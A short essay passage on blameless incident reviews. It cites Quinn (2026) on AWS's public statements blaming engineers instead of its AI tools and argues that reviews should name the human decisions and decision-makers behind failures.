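A company's public statements affect these reviews too. Amazon says its teams have examined failures together for more than two decades to learn from them, whether or not customers noticed. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses the company of blaming its engineers in public to protect its AI tools. He doesn't think the tools are unusually dangerous, and he praises how AWS normally handles its failures. His claim about Amazon's motives is an opinion, but engineers also read the company's statements, and someone who sees "user error" in one may be less open at the next review.

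A blameless review should still name decisions and the people who made them. If the invented team wrote only that "the process allowed a faulty change", the head of engineering would never have to explain why she planned for 100 changes when there was time to review only 60. Writing "the AI made a mistake" would likewise let everyone involved avoid explaining their decisions, and it would leave no one responsible for the repairs.
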